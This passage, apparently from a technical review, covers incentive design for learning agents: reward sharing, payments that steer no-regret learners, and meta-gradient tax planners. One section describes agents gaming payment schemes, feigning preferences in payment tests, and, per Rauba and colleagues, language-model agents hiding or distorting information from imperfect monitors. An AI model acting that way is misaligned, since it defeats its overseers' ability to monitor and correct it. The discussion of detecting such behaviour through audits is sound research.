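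Agents steered towards equity alone or welfare alone were equal but harvested few apples. The welfare result is odd because the prosocial baseline is itself a budget-balanced sharing matrix, with every entry equal to 1/7, so a good matrix was available to D3C but it didn't find it. In Gemp and colleagues' experiments with a five-player Clean Up, D3C with the welfare goal had raised both total and individual rewards, and the agents also took turns. The studies used different numbers of agents and different learning algorithms, so it isn't clear why D3C succeeded in one and failed in the other.

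The trained agents also played with unfamiliar partners, including free riders, turn-takers and agents that cleaned only if others did, in six or seven test scenarios (the paper gives both numbers). Agents trained on welfare plus equity earned the highest average reward, beating even agents trained directly on those scenarios, which were meant to provide an upper limit. Their lead over the directly trained agents probably reflects how poorly those agents were trained more than the strength of training on welfare plus equity.

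All the Clean Up results come from three runs per method. If two methods were equally good, all three runs of the first would beat all three runs of the second by chance one time in 20. Kwon and colleagues compared five methods on several measures, so some of the differences could be due to chance. They presented the work at a workshop and called the result with unfamiliar partners unexpected. That result is a good reason to repeat the experiment with more seeds, but it doesn't yet justify adding equity to every objective.

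Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, do without the weights, which are difficult to find, and change the agents' learning steps instead. They object that D3C and its extension rely on Nash equilibria, which are harder to find than the minimum of a neural network's loss. In their method, the agents follow the gradient of the collective loss, plus a correction that includes the gradients of their individual losses. The researchers prove that, near a point where learning could stop, choosing the right sign for the correction pulls the agents towards stable solutions and pushes them away from unstable ones. They report better results than earlier methods on Clean Up and on a StarCraft II battle with ten agents. But the designer has to control how the agents learn, which is more than reward sharing requires.

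### How much sharing is enough

D3C finds some set of weights that works. An owner who has to give up part of a real reward would also like to know the smallest share that is enough. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, treat sharing as a contract that the agents sign once, before the game. In the simplest version, each agent keeps a proportion $s$ of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others:

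$$r_i' = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i} r_j.$$

The *self-interest level* of a game is the largest $s$ at which every agent still prefers to cooperate. In a similar calculation for the four drivers, the all-shortcut arrangement stops being an equilibrium once each driver keeps less than two-thirds of its own travel time. But the even split is an equilibrium only if each driver keeps at most 4/13, or about 31%, which is close to the 25% of equal sharing. Willis and colleagues find that how much agents must share also depends on who affects whom. In some games, the right pattern of transfers keeps the required share from growing with the number of players, while in others a large group has to share almost everything.

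In larger games, the self-interest level has to be estimated experimentally. For *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), Willis and colleagues trained seven agents in Clean Up on their own rewards, then gradually increased the sharing. Over five runs, they estimated the level at between 0.25 and 0.29. At 0.25, another agent's apple is worth half as much to an agent as one of its own. In one recorded run, an agent cleaned full-time and got all its reward from its share of the others' harvest. In another game, in which agents pick different kinds of mushrooms, sharing didn't help. Further analysis showed that the selfish agents had failed to learn that picking the mushrooms that benefit everyone also increased their own long-term reward.

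Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, tested the same scheme in nine games. The columns of the table show how much another agent's reward counts compared with an agent's own, and the entries are average returns:

| Game | 0 (no sharing) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 (common reward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
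| Cooperative mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

In Clean Up, agents that counted others' rewards at half weight earned nearly twice the return of agents given a common reward. The gap is large even though returns varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 340 at half weight and 90 for the common reward. The best ratio matches the earlier estimate of 0.25 for seven agents, though the two studies have several authors in common. Guo and colleagues attribute the result to the credit assignment problem, which partial sharing eases because each agent keeps more of its own reward. In Gift Refinement, by contrast, where agents profit by handing tokens to each other, even a small reduction in sharing brings back free riding.

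In the investment simulation of *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), companies and investors trained on the sum of all rewards did not find the highest-welfare policies with more than four agents, over ten runs at each group size. Summed rewards can also work for small groups of language models. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) used them to train cooperative partners for a two-player game of trust and division.

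### Unequal shares and private rewards

A common reward also does not prevent unequal outcomes. In a two-agent version of Clean Up, *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) found that a method maximising total reward achieved a high total but left large differences between the agents. Kwon and colleagues added equity to the objective to address this. In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) changed the mixture so that agents share the logarithms of their payoffs.

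Suppose two agents get 4 each if both cooperate, and an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 1. Let $\alpha$ be the weight an agent gives to the other's payoff. With ordinary sharing, cooperation is stable once $\alpha$ is at least $(5-4)/(4-1) = 1/3$. With logarithms, the threshold is

$$\alpha = \frac{\log 5 - \log 4}{\log 4 - \log 1} \approx 0.16.$$

The agents need to share less because the logarithm measures proportional changes, and the defector's payoff rises by only a quarter while the other agent's falls by three-quarters. But the result depends on what a payoff of zero means, which designers who use this method have to decide. For example, adding 10 to every payoff leaves the dilemma and the ordinary threshold unchanged but raises the logarithmic threshold to 0.29.

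All these schemes require agents to know each other's rewards. In D3C, every agent broadcasts its reward at each step. Cars from competing manufacturers might refuse to disclose their rewards, or they might exaggerate their losses, which brings back the problem of honest reporting behind Roberts' theorem. An agent that shares its rewards can also meet partners that accept them without sharing their own. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang et al., 2024) addresses this problem with agents that adjust how much reward they give each partner based on the relationship they infer with it.

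*Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, published in October 2026, removes the need to broadcast rewards. Each agent learns a model that predicts its own reward from what it observes and does. It applies the model to another agent's observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in that agent's place. In Clean Up, agents that used these estimates did as well as agents that saw the true rewards. When the agents were also averse to inequality, they produced more in total and left the worst-off agent with more than twice as much. In a game about restraint in harvesting apples, true rewards led to the highest total, but almost all of the extra went to one agent.

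This still requires agents to see what the others observe and do during training. The estimates are also only accurate if all the agents have the same reward function, as they did in the main experiments. For example, a taxi that used its own reward function to estimate a delivery van's rewards would count the van's empty passenger seat as a loss.

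## Paying agents to reach a chosen equilibrium

Reward sharing works only if agents count each other's rewards as their own. A designer who can't arrange that can pay the agents instead. Payments achieve the most when the agents would keep up the new behaviour after the payments stop. The two agents stuck with an old communication protocol are an example, since neither would go back once both had switched.

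Game theorists call this problem the *stag hunt*. Two hunters each choose between a stag and a hare. The stag is worth 1 to each of them if both hunt it, but 0 to a hunter who goes after it alone. A hare is always worth 0.5. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are Nash equilibria, but the second is worth half as much. Stag is the better choice only if the other hunter is more than 50% likely to choose it too, so learners that start out cautious end up with hares. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026) follows learners from four starting points in a version of this game, and three of the four lead to the worse equilibrium.

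### Making stag the safe choice

Suppose the designer pays each hunter a small bonus $a$ when both hunt stag, and $0.5 + a$ when that hunter hunts stag alone. A hunter's total reward is then as follows:

| Choice | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag, without payments | 1 | 0 |
| Stag, with payments | 1 + a | 0.5 + a |
| Hare | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the payments, hunting stag is better than hunting hare by at least $a$, whatever the other hunter does. The larger payment compensates a hunter who hunts stag alone. Once both hunt stag, the designer pays each of them only $a$.

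The same idea works in any game in which the agents move once, at the same time, and the target is an equilibrium without randomising. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the designer can pay agent $i$

$$p_i = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if every agent plays its part in the target,} \\ 1 + \alpha & \text{if agent } i \text{ does but some other agent doesn't,} \\ 0 & \text{if agent } i \text{ doesn't.} \end{cases}$$

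Monderer and Tennenholtz published the version without the bonus in 2004. It costs nothing when every agent plays its target action, but other actions can tie with the target action, and a learner might settle on one of them. Zhang and colleagues add the bonus $\alpha$ to break these ties.

### The steering problem

Zhang and colleagues generalise this problem. The designer, whom they call a mediator, knows the game and every agent's payoffs and has picked a target equilibrium. In each of $T$ rounds, the designer offers nonnegative payments for the agents' actions. Unlike designers who model a particular learning rule, this one knows only that the agents are no-regret learners and how large their regret can get. Regret here counts the payments as part of each agent's income.

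The designer succeeds if two averages go to zero as $T$ grows. One is the payment per round. The other is the *directness gap*, which measures how far the agents' play is from the target. In a one-move game it is

$$\sum_z \left| \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t(z) - d(z) \right|,$$

where $x_t(z)$ is the probability of outcome $z$ in round $t$, and $d(z)$ is 1 for the target and 0 for everything else. If the hunters both hunt stag in 90% of rounds, the gap is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

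Suppose that each hunter's total regret is at most $\sqrt{T}$, or 100 over 10,000 rounds. Each time a hunter chooses hare, it earns at least $a$ less than it would have earned with stag. With a bonus of $a = 0.1$, it can choose hare at most 1,000 times, a tenth of the rounds. The designer pays each hunter at most 0.15 per round on average, which covers the 0.1 bonus and an extra 0.5 in the tenth of rounds when the other hunter doesn't turn up. A bonus of 0.01 would cost less at the target, but the regret bound would then allow a hunter to choose hare in all 10,000 rounds, so it would guarantee nothing. The best balance is a bonus that shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/4}$, which makes the average payment and the directness gap shrink at the same rate. Leaving out constants, $T^{-1/4}$ is 0.1 at 10,000 rounds and 0.01 at 100 million.

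### Why a fixed budget fails

A designer with unlimited money could pay the agents to do anything. Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget can guarantee steering the agents to the chosen equilibrium, so a designer cannot count on paying the hunters until they are used to hunting stag and then stopping.

Their proof uses a two-player coordination game, but the argument also works for the stag hunt. Suppose the designer has 10 units to spend, and the hunters choose hare whenever that is an equilibrium of the game with that round's payments. To stop it being one, the designer has to offer some hunter more than 0.5 for hunting stag alone. Whenever that happens, the hunter takes the offer while the other stays with hare, which costs the designer more than 0.5. The money runs out in fewer than 20 such rounds, and the hunters then choose hare forever. They have regret only from those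 few rounds, so their average regret goes to zero. (The full proof adds a step that keeps their regret within the agreed limit from the beginning.)

These hunters behave perversely, but they satisfy the designer's only assumption, which is that they are no-regret learners. Ordinary learners might well keep hunting stag after the payments stop, since neither gains by switching alone.

The designer's total spending must therefore grow, but it can grow more slowly than the number of rounds. An average of $T^{-1/4}$ per round gives a total of $T^{3/4}$, which is 1,000 units after 10,000 rounds and a million after 100 million.

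### When the designer sees only what happened

In games with several moves, an agent's strategy includes plans for situations that may never come up. If the designer can see these plans, which Zhang and colleagues call full feedback, a cap of 3 on each payment is enough. The designer pays each agent a bonus for following its target strategy. It also compensates the agent for whatever the others did, so that the agent's strategy affects its reward as it would if all the others had followed their target strategies. The rates are the same as in one-move games.

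Usually the designer sees only the moves the agents actually made, and then no fixed cap on the payments works for every game. Zhang and colleagues show this with a stag hunt for $n$ hunters that has $n + 1$ equally likely situations. In $n$ of them, one hunter chooses alone and gets 0.5 for hare and nothing for stag. In the last, the hunters choose one after another, starting with a random hunter. If all choose stag, each gets 1, but if anyone chooses hare, the hunt ends immediately and everyone gets nothing. The hunters can't tell which situation they are in.

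The best equilibrium is for everyone to choose stag. But if all the others choose hare, a hunter who chooses stag loses $0.5/(n+1)$ on average. The designer can offset this loss without also paying at the target equilibrium in only one case, when that hunter begins the joint hunt with stag and the next one chooses hare. This happens with probability $1/(n(n+1))$, so the payment must exceed $n/2$, which is 5 for ten hunters and 50 for a hundred.

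The designer can avoid this by letting the largest payment grow with $T$. Each agent that follows the target strategy gets a small bonus $\alpha$ if all the others do too, and a large payment $P$ if any of them doesn't. With regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, $P$ grows as $T^{1/8}$. The directness gap still shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$, but the average payment shrinks only as $T^{-1/8}$, so reducing the average payment to 0.1 takes 100 million rounds instead of 10,000.

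The constants make this worse. If regret is exactly $\sqrt{T}$, the theorem applies only after at least $65{,}536\,|Z|^4$ rounds, where $|Z|$ is the number of ways the game can end. For a game with ten endings, that is about 655 million rounds. Zhang and colleagues didn't try to find the best constants, and they call the theorem's settings very extreme.

In their experiments, they fixed $P$ and adjusted the bonus to the current directness gap. The agents learned with CFR+, an algorithm developed for poker, and played for ten iterations before any payments began. In most of the games, a $P$ of 8 or less was enough for the agents to reach the exact target in a finite number of iterations. Steering can be much faster than guaranteed, at least for agents that use this algorithm.

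### Why some targets need advice

Payments alone can't steer agents to an equilibrium in which they randomise. Suppose two programs each gain 1 if they run on the same server and lose 1 if they don't, while a third program loses 10 if they share. The three programs' total payoff is −8 when the first two share and −2 when they don't. The designer wants to keep them apart, but that isn't an equilibrium. The best equilibrium has each of the two choose its server by coin toss, for an average total of −5.

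When one program tosses a coin, the other does equally well on either server, so it has no reason to keep tossing a coin itself. The programs may settle on a shared server in any round where that is an equilibrium. To rule out both shared servers, the designer would have to keep making payments that don't shrink.

The designer can solve this by tossing the coins and privately advising each program which server to use. Following the advice is then a single strategy with no randomising, and the designer can steer the programs to it with the usual payments. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with an earlier scheme in which agents that received advice had to obey it at first, even against their own interest.

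Advice can also coordinate agents in ways that separate coin tosses can't. For the two agents that blocked each other at a door, the designer could draw lots and tell one to go and the other to wait. Each would do best to follow its advice if the other did. With advice, the designer can reach any *Bayes-correlated equilibrium* at the same rates as before. These equilibria are a broad class of arrangements in which no agent gains by ignoring its advice.

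So far the designer has known the target from the start. Zhang and colleagues also describe an online version for a designer who has only a global objective. The designer runs a no-regret algorithm too, which moves towards advice that scores well on the objective and away from advice that the agents would gain by ignoring. The rates are slightly slower:

| What the designer sees | Target | Average payment | Directness gap | Both at 10,000 rounds | Both at 100 million |
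|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full strategies, or a one-move game | Known | $T^{-1/4}$ | $T^{-1/4}$ | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.01, 0.01 |
| Only the moves that agents made | Known | $T^{-1/8}$ | $T^{-1/4}$ | 0.32, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.01 |
| Full strategies, or a one-move game | Found while steering | $T^{-1/6}$ | $T^{-1/6}$ | 0.22, 0.22 | 0.05, 0.05 |

Zhang and colleagues left open whether a designer who sees only the agents' moves can find the target while steering in a game with several moves.

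### Steering without knowing what the agents want

*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) concludes that a designer can pay agents to reach a chosen equilibrium without knowing their payoffs at the start. The designer learns about them by offering the agents money.

Suppose the designer wants to learn how much better hare is than stag for a hunter whose partner hunts hare, and the true difference is 0.5. The designer offers the partner 2 for hunting hare, which outweighs anything else the partner could gain. The designer then offers the hunter 0.25 for choosing stag in one test and 0.75 in another. A no-regret hunter mostly chooses hare in the first test and stag in the second. After allowing for the rounds in which the hunters were still learning, the designer can conclude that the difference is between 0.2 and 0.8. The designer then repeats the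 process with two new offers within that range, narrowing it further each time. Each step needs two offers because an offer close to the true difference may give an unclear result.

The tests have to be long to guarantee a correct answer. If each hunter's regret in a test of $N$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{N}$, the method needs 9,216 rounds for each of the first two tests. Narrowing the range for this one number to less than 0.1 takes about 1.7 million rounds. Halving the permitted error roughly quadruples the time, and Yorulmaz and Başar show that no method can improve much on this. In games with several moves, the agents also have to reach the situation the designer is asking about, so the tests take longer if that situation is rare.

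The full method, Learn-Compute-Steer, uses about $T^{3/4}$ of the $T$ rounds for tests. In the other rounds, the designer gives advice and makes the same two kinds of payment as before, a small bonus when everyone follows the advice and a large payment to those who follow it when someone else doesn't. The designer keeps improving the advice as the tests produce better estimates. With high probability, the average payment shrinks as $T^{-1/8}$ and the directness gap as $T^{-1/4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. These are the rates in the table's middle row, where the designer knew both the payoffs and the target. The shortfall from the best equilibrium also shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$, although "best" here means best within a narrower class of equilibria than the one Zhang and colleagues used.

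The rates are a poor guide to runs of ordinary length. With two agents and 10,000 rounds, the method offers an agent a payment of about 51 for following its advice when the other agent doesn't, though no payoff in the game exceeds 1. It also leaves only 1,000 rounds for tests. On that schedule, even the first stag-hunt test above would finish only after about 190,000 rounds, and the tests for games with several moves are longer.

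Yorulmaz and Başar's simulations look better than this. In a stag hunt, the agents began to follow the advice after their first few updates, though the advice took longer to improve. In a simplified form of poker, the payments and both gaps fell after an initial period. But the plots cover only the steering rounds, so they leave out what the designer paid during the tests.

The designer labels each test, and the steering rounds as a whole, with a *context*. The method also relies on the unusual assumption that each agent keeps a separate memory for every context, updates it only in rounds with that label, and has low regret within each one. Low regret overall would not be enough, because an agent with a total regret of 1,000 over a million rounds could have all of it in one short test, and its choices there would then reveal nothing about its payoffs.

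A company that writes its agents' software can give them a separate memory for each payment scheme. Commuters will probably remember last week's bonus even if the city gives this week's scheme a new name. Agents from other owners fall somewhere in between, and the designer may have no way to check how they learn. Yorulmaz and Başar describe relaxing the assumption of separate memories as an important direction for further work.

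### Targets that the agents would leave

All the targets so far have been equilibria, so the agents needed little incentive to stay at them. The designer's target for the four drivers on the Braess network, an even split, is not an equilibrium, because each driver could save 15 minutes by taking the shortcut. A city that can only hand out rewards therefore has to pay each driver more than 15 minutes' worth every day, or more than 60 minutes' worth in total. The even split saves 60 minutes in total compared with everyone taking the shortcut, so the payments exceed the savings. A toll would avoid that cost, but payments in the steering problem can't be negative.

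*A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) studies such targets in an investment game. Two agents decide whether to invest without knowing whether times are good or bad. The designer knows, and can send them a public signal. An agent that doesn't invest gets 0, and one that invests alone gets $z$. If both invest, each gets $z + y_G$ in good times and $z + y_B$ in bad times, where $y_G$ is positive and $y_B$ negative.

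For example, let $z = 1$, $y_G = 1$ and $y_B = -4$, with good and bad times equally likely. If both agents always invest, each gets 2 in good times and −3 in bad times, an average of −0.5. A designer can't use signals to get both agents to invest every time, because whatever the signals reveal, each would still lose 0.5 per round on average and would do better never to invest.

For the same reason, the payments can't shrink to zero over time. A no-regret agent keeps investing only if that earns it, in the long run, at least as much as never investing, so the designer has to pay each agent an average of at least 0.5 per round for as long as the game lasts. Yorulmaz and colleagues also give a payment that is always large enough, any $M$ above $-(z + y_B)$, which is 3 in this example. (The paper prints the condition without the minus sign, but the argument needs it.) It makes investing worthwhile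 even for agents who know that times are bad. If the designer reveals nothing, only the average matters to the agents, and anything above 0.5 is enough. Withholding information can therefore make the payments much smaller, although information can't replace them here.

Yorulmaz and colleagues use information to speed up learning instead. Before the repeated game begins, the designer commits to a rule for sending signals. The agents work out their best joint response and start learning from there. By the paper's formula, starting with a 90% probability of investing instead of 50% lowers the bound on the directness gap by about 28%, at 95% confidence. The approach is demanding because the agents must be able to calculate a joint best response before the game and then learn by trial and error once it starts.

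### Agents that work the scheme

All these guarantees depend on regret, which ignores how the other agents would have responded if an agent had changed its strategy. Agents that account for these responses can sometimes earn more by having high regret.

Suppose the designer of a stag hunt uses the payment scheme meant for someone who sees only the agents' moves. At 10,000 rounds, leaving out constants, each hunter gets a bonus of 0.32 if both hunt stag, and a lone stag hunter gets 3.2. If both always hunt stag, each earns 1.32 per round. If they instead take turns hunting stag alone, each earns 3.2 in one round and 0.5 in the next, an average of 1.85. Both have high regret, because whenever one hunts hare it could have earned 1.32 by hunting stag. But they earn more than they would by both hunting stag, and the designer pays 3.2 every round without ever getting them to hunt stag together.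 With the payment of 51 in Learn-Compute-Steer, taking turns would earn each hunter more than 25 per round.

The smaller payment of $0.5 + a$ doesn't create this temptation, since hunters who took turns would average only $0.5 + a/2$. The problem comes from the large payments the designer needs when the agents' full strategies are hidden. Agents that remember earlier rounds might find the scheme by trial and error, without planning it.

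Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that designers should expect strategic behaviour from teams of language-model agents. In economics, a *principal-agent problem* arises when a principal delegates a task to an agent that has different goals and knows things the principal doesn't. The agent may hide what it does (*moral hazard*) or what kind of agent it is (*adverse selection*). The *agency loss* is the resulting difference between what the principal wanted and what happens. Rauba and colleagues argue that hiding or distorting information is a rational response to imperfect monitoring if an agent has its own goals and private information and knows about the oversight.

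A principal pays for results because it can't see the agent's actions. In Rauba and colleagues' example, an employer can't see whether a gold miner is working hard. A $100 bonus for finding gold raises the employer's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433. Steering payments based on the agents' moves work in a similar way. Rauba and colleagues also doubt that better technology will make agents fully observable. A principal can't read a language model's strategy from its parameters, and checking everything an agent does could take as much work as doing the task. If they are right, designers of teams of language-model agents can't count on the faster rates that full feedback allows.

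The payment tests are vulnerable to adverse selection. Suppose a game has two equilibria, each better for a different agent. One agent could turn down bonuses in the tests to appear unwilling ever to stick to the other agent's preferred equilibrium. The designer would then advise the first agent's preferred equilibrium instead. In a run of 10,000 rounds, the agent would give up some bonuses in 1,000 test rounds to get more favourable advice in the other 9,000.

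Rauba and colleagues present an argument but no new experiments. Their evidence that language models act strategically comes from other studies, including simulations in which models faced replacement or a conflict between goals. They answer the objection that language models may not be rational by pointing out that developers train them to optimise objectives. But training a model on one objective doesn't make it maximise its payoff in whatever game it plays later. The agents in Goodyear and colleagues' traffic experiment, for example, chose very different routes depending on how the experimenters presented earlier rounds. This sensitivity to presentation is as much a problem for a designer who relies on a regret bound as for a theory that assumes calculating agents.

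A designer can at least notice when hunters take turns, because the theorems limit the average payment for agents with a given regret bound. If payments stay above that limit, the agents aren't learning as the designer assumed. Rauba and colleagues suggest audits that start when agents behave unusually, and persistently high payments would be a good reason to start one. An agent that consistently turns down bonuses in the payment tests is harder to catch, because it behaves exactly like an agent with different payoffs.

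## Learning the incentives while the agents learn

The guarantees for paying no-regret learners hold only over very long runs, and most require the designer to choose an equilibrium first. A designer can instead learn the incentive while the agents learn. The agents update their behaviour under the current incentive, and the designer then updates the incentive according to how that change in behaviour affected the global objective. This is a two-level problem because the best incentive depends on what the agents learn, which in turn depends on the incentive.

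### One agent and one price

Suppose an agent decides how many hours $x$ to spend cleaning a river, and the designer pays it $p$ per hour. Its payoff is

$$-(x-1)^2 + px,$$

so it cleans for one hour if nobody pays it. The designer wants three hours. The agent learns by taking small steps in the direction that raises its payoff. The slope of the payoff is $-2(x-1) + p$, so with a step size of $s$ its next choice is

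$$x' = x + s\,\big(-2(x-1) + p\big).$$

Each extra unit of $p$ therefore changes the next $x$ by $s$. If the designer scores the result as $G = -(x'-3)^2$, the chain rule gives the effect of the price on the score:

$$\frac{dG}{dp} = \underbrace{-2(x'-3)}_{\text{effect of behaviour on } G} \times \underbrace{s}_{\text{effect of price on behaviour}}.$$

With $s = 0.1$, $x = 1$ and no payment, this is 0.4, so the designer raises the price a little. The agent takes another step, and the designer recalculates. If the designer's steps are small enough, $x$ settles at 3 and $p$ at 4. No other price would hold the agent there, since its slope at $x = 3$ is $-4 + p$.

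The designer reached that price by seeing what the agent did and knowing how strongly one learning step responds to the price, without having to solve for it or even know that the agent would clean for one hour unpaid.

### Meta-gradients for a group

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same chain rule to groups of agents that use neural networks. Their method, MetaGrad, replaces the single price with another neural network, which sets the incentives from the state of the environment and the agents' actions. Call its parameters $\eta$ and the parameters of agent $i$ after its update $\hat\theta_i$. With $\psi$ for the cost of the incentives, the designer follows the gradient

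$$\sum_i \left(\frac{\partial \hat\theta_i}{\partial \eta}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial G}{\partial \hat\theta_i} \;-\; \frac{\partial \psi}{\partial \eta}.$$

The first factor is the counterpart of $s$. A gradient of this kind, which passes through somebody else's learning step, is a *meta-gradient*. Each cycle has three stages:

1. The agents act under the current incentives and update their policies.
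2. They act again with the new policies, and the designer scores this second run.
3. The designer updates the incentives, and the agents use the second run for their next update.

Scoring the second run matters because an incentive does not change the agents' behaviour until they have learned from it. If the designer is an ordinary reinforcement learner that judges each incentive by the reward in the same run, it gets no information about the incentive's effect.

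Yang and colleagues compared the two designs in a small game called Escape Room. An agent gets 10 points for leaving through a door, but the door opens only if enough other agents pull a lever, and each agent who pulls it loses 1 point. The designer can reward an action with up to 2 points. With five agents and two needed at the lever, the best total after subtracting the designer's rewards is just under 26. Three agents gain 10 each, two lose 1 each, and the designer gives those two slightly more than 1 each. MetaGrad reached about 26 with five agents, and about 40 with ten agents and five needed at the lever. In a two-agent version, it learned to give slightly more than 1 point to the agent at the lever and nothing to the agent at the door.

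The ordinary reinforcement learner failed in seven of eight runs, and its one success used the random seed the experimenters had used to tune its settings. It struggles because a payment of 0.9 gets nobody to pull the lever, and so appears no better than no payment. MetaGrad also did much better in a two-agent version of Clean Up, where it paid one agent to clean while the other picked apples.

MetaGrad uses the agents' parameters and learning steps. An operator that trains its own agents has these, but a city would not have them for companies' cars. Yang and colleagues suggest fitting a model to each agent's observed behaviour instead, as earlier methods have done, but their experiments use the real parameters.

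### Taxes in a simulated economy

The hardest test was Gather-Trade-Build, a simulated economy in which agents with different skills collect materials, trade them and build houses for coins. A planner sets the tax rates for seven income brackets and divides the revenue equally among the agents. The planner's objective is total income multiplied by an index of equality, which is 1 if everyone has the same amount and 0 if one agent has everything.

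Zheng and colleagues had used this economy for the AI Economist, in which the tax planner is an ordinary reinforcement learner that trains alongside the workers. They first trained the workers without taxes and then phased the taxes in, because training was otherwise unstable. MetaGrad did not need this preparation, and over four runs it scored higher than both the US federal tax rates and Yang and colleagues' reconstruction of the AI Economist. Under MetaGrad, incomes were less equal than under the federal rates, but less skilled workers still had more after tax because they sold more materials to skilled builders.

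When all the planners started with workers trained without taxes, MetaGrad's score collapsed late in one of its four runs. The reconstructed AI Economist never outperformed the federal tax rates in that test, although the original had done so. Part of MetaGrad's advantage may therefore come from a weak reconstruction of the AI Economist. That advantage was also much smaller than in Escape Room. Yang and colleagues explain that workers earn something at any tax rate, so an ordinary learner always gets some feedback.

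In recent versions, a language model sets the taxes. *LLM Economist* (2025) simulates 100 workers, each choosing to work between 0 and 100 hours a week, over 3,000 steps. Each tax year lasts 128 steps, which gives the workers time to adapt before rates change again. All the experiments use Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from 2024. The workers therefore respond to what they read about taxes and income, and there is no learning step to differentiate. The paper compares the planner's rates with the 2024 federal rates and with rates from the economist Emmanuel Saez's formula, which uses an estimate of how strongly incomes respond to taxes. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that its language-model planner had the best social outcome of four tax systems, including Saez's, and made incomes more equal without much loss of output.

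These planners are easier to connect to unfamiliar agents because they don't need access to any agent's parameters. But *LLM Economist* applies Saez's formula only once, at the start, so its comparison favours a planner that can revise its tax rates. It is also unclear how closely a language model's choice of working hours resembles a person's. If the simulated workers respond less to taxes than real people do, a planner that has adapted to them will set real taxes too high.

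### The cost of looking one update ahead

In all of Yang and colleagues' experiments, MetaGrad looked only one update ahead. It can therefore choose poorly when an incentive's delayed effects differ from its immediate ones. Suppose a skilled worker earns 90 coins and a less skilled one earns 10, and the planner's score is total coins multiplied by equality. If equality is 0.2, the score is 20. If the planner takes all income and shares it equally, equality rises to 1 and the score to 100. But the skilled worker no longer has much reason to work. If that worker later cuts back to 10 coins, the score returns to 20 and total output is four-fifths lower than at the start.

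Something similar happened in a run that Yang and colleagues examined closely. By episode 1,300, high taxes on skilled workers had made incomes after redistribution nearly uniform, and the score peaked. Output then collapsed, reaching its lowest point near episode 8,900. MetaGrad changed the rates, and output recovered between episodes 25,000 and 100,000. The simulated slump wasted only computing time, but a government using the same method on real workers would have caused a depression before correcting the rates.

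Looking one update ahead can also make a designer too cautious. In the river example, suppose the designer pays a cost of $0.1p^2$ on top of its loss of $(x-3)^2$ for missing the target. It feels the whole cost of a higher price at once but sees only part of the benefit, because the agent is still adjusting. With $s = 0.1$, the price it settles on depends on how many of the agent's updates it takes into account:

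| Updates ahead | Extra hours per unit of price | Final price | Final hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 2.51 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 2.76 | 2.38 |
| All | 0.50 | 2.86 | 2.43 |

With one update, the designer's total loss is 1.96, compared with a minimum of 1.14. Without the extra cost, all four designers would end at the right price of 4.

*Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018) studies the same weakness in programs that tune another learner's step size. On a simple test problem, choosing the step size that looks best after one update is optimal if there is no noise or if the problem is equally steep in every direction, but does badly when the problem is noisy and much steeper in some directions than in others, as it is in most neural network training. The paper analyses step sizes, not payments, but the agents in these economies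 are also neural networks.

A designer can avoid the problem by calculating where the agents will end up. In *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, Wei, Han and Fu (2026) choose payments under the constraint that every agent plays a best response to them. Their algorithm provably converges to a stationary point, where small changes bring no further improvement, though a better scheme may exist. They tested it on a simulated grid where the agents affect the designer's score but not each other. The designer must know each agent's decision problem in full.

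The method also assumes that an agent with several equally good choices picks the one the designer prefers. In Escape Room, it would treat a payment of exactly 1 as enough to get the lever pulled, even though that payment would leave the agent indifferent.

### The Good Shepherd

*The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster et al., 2022) scores the designer's policy, which it calls the mechanism, on its total return while the agents, called participants, learn. In the inner loop, new participants start with random strategies and take a fixed number of learning steps while the mechanism stays the same. The outer loop then updates the mechanism to improve its total return over those steps, and the inner loop starts again with new participants.

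One version calculates the gradient through the participants' entire learning process. Another treats that process as a black box, running many slightly altered copies of the mechanism and moving towards those that scored well. The black-box version requires far less knowledge of how the participants learn, but far more simulation. For each of 12 two-player games, Balaguer and colleagues used 10,000 outer updates, with 256 copies per update and 50 learning steps per copy, or 128 million learning steps per game.

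In these 12 games, the mechanism was one of the two players and maximised its own return. It matched the best of several well-known strategies in 11 and clearly beat them all in the prisoner's dilemma. In the version with gradients, the strategies it beat included LOLA, which projects the other player's learning forward from that player's current strategy. These results show that the mechanism can influence another learner, but they provide little evidence about welfare, which was not its objective.

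Their second test was an investment game with welfare as the objective. Four participants with unequal endowments each decide what fraction to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and the mechanism divides it among them. If it divides the fund equally, a participant who contributes 1 gets back only 0.4, so selfish participants contribute nothing. If it pays in proportion to contributions, each participant gets back 1.6 for every 1 contributed and eventually learns to contribute everything.

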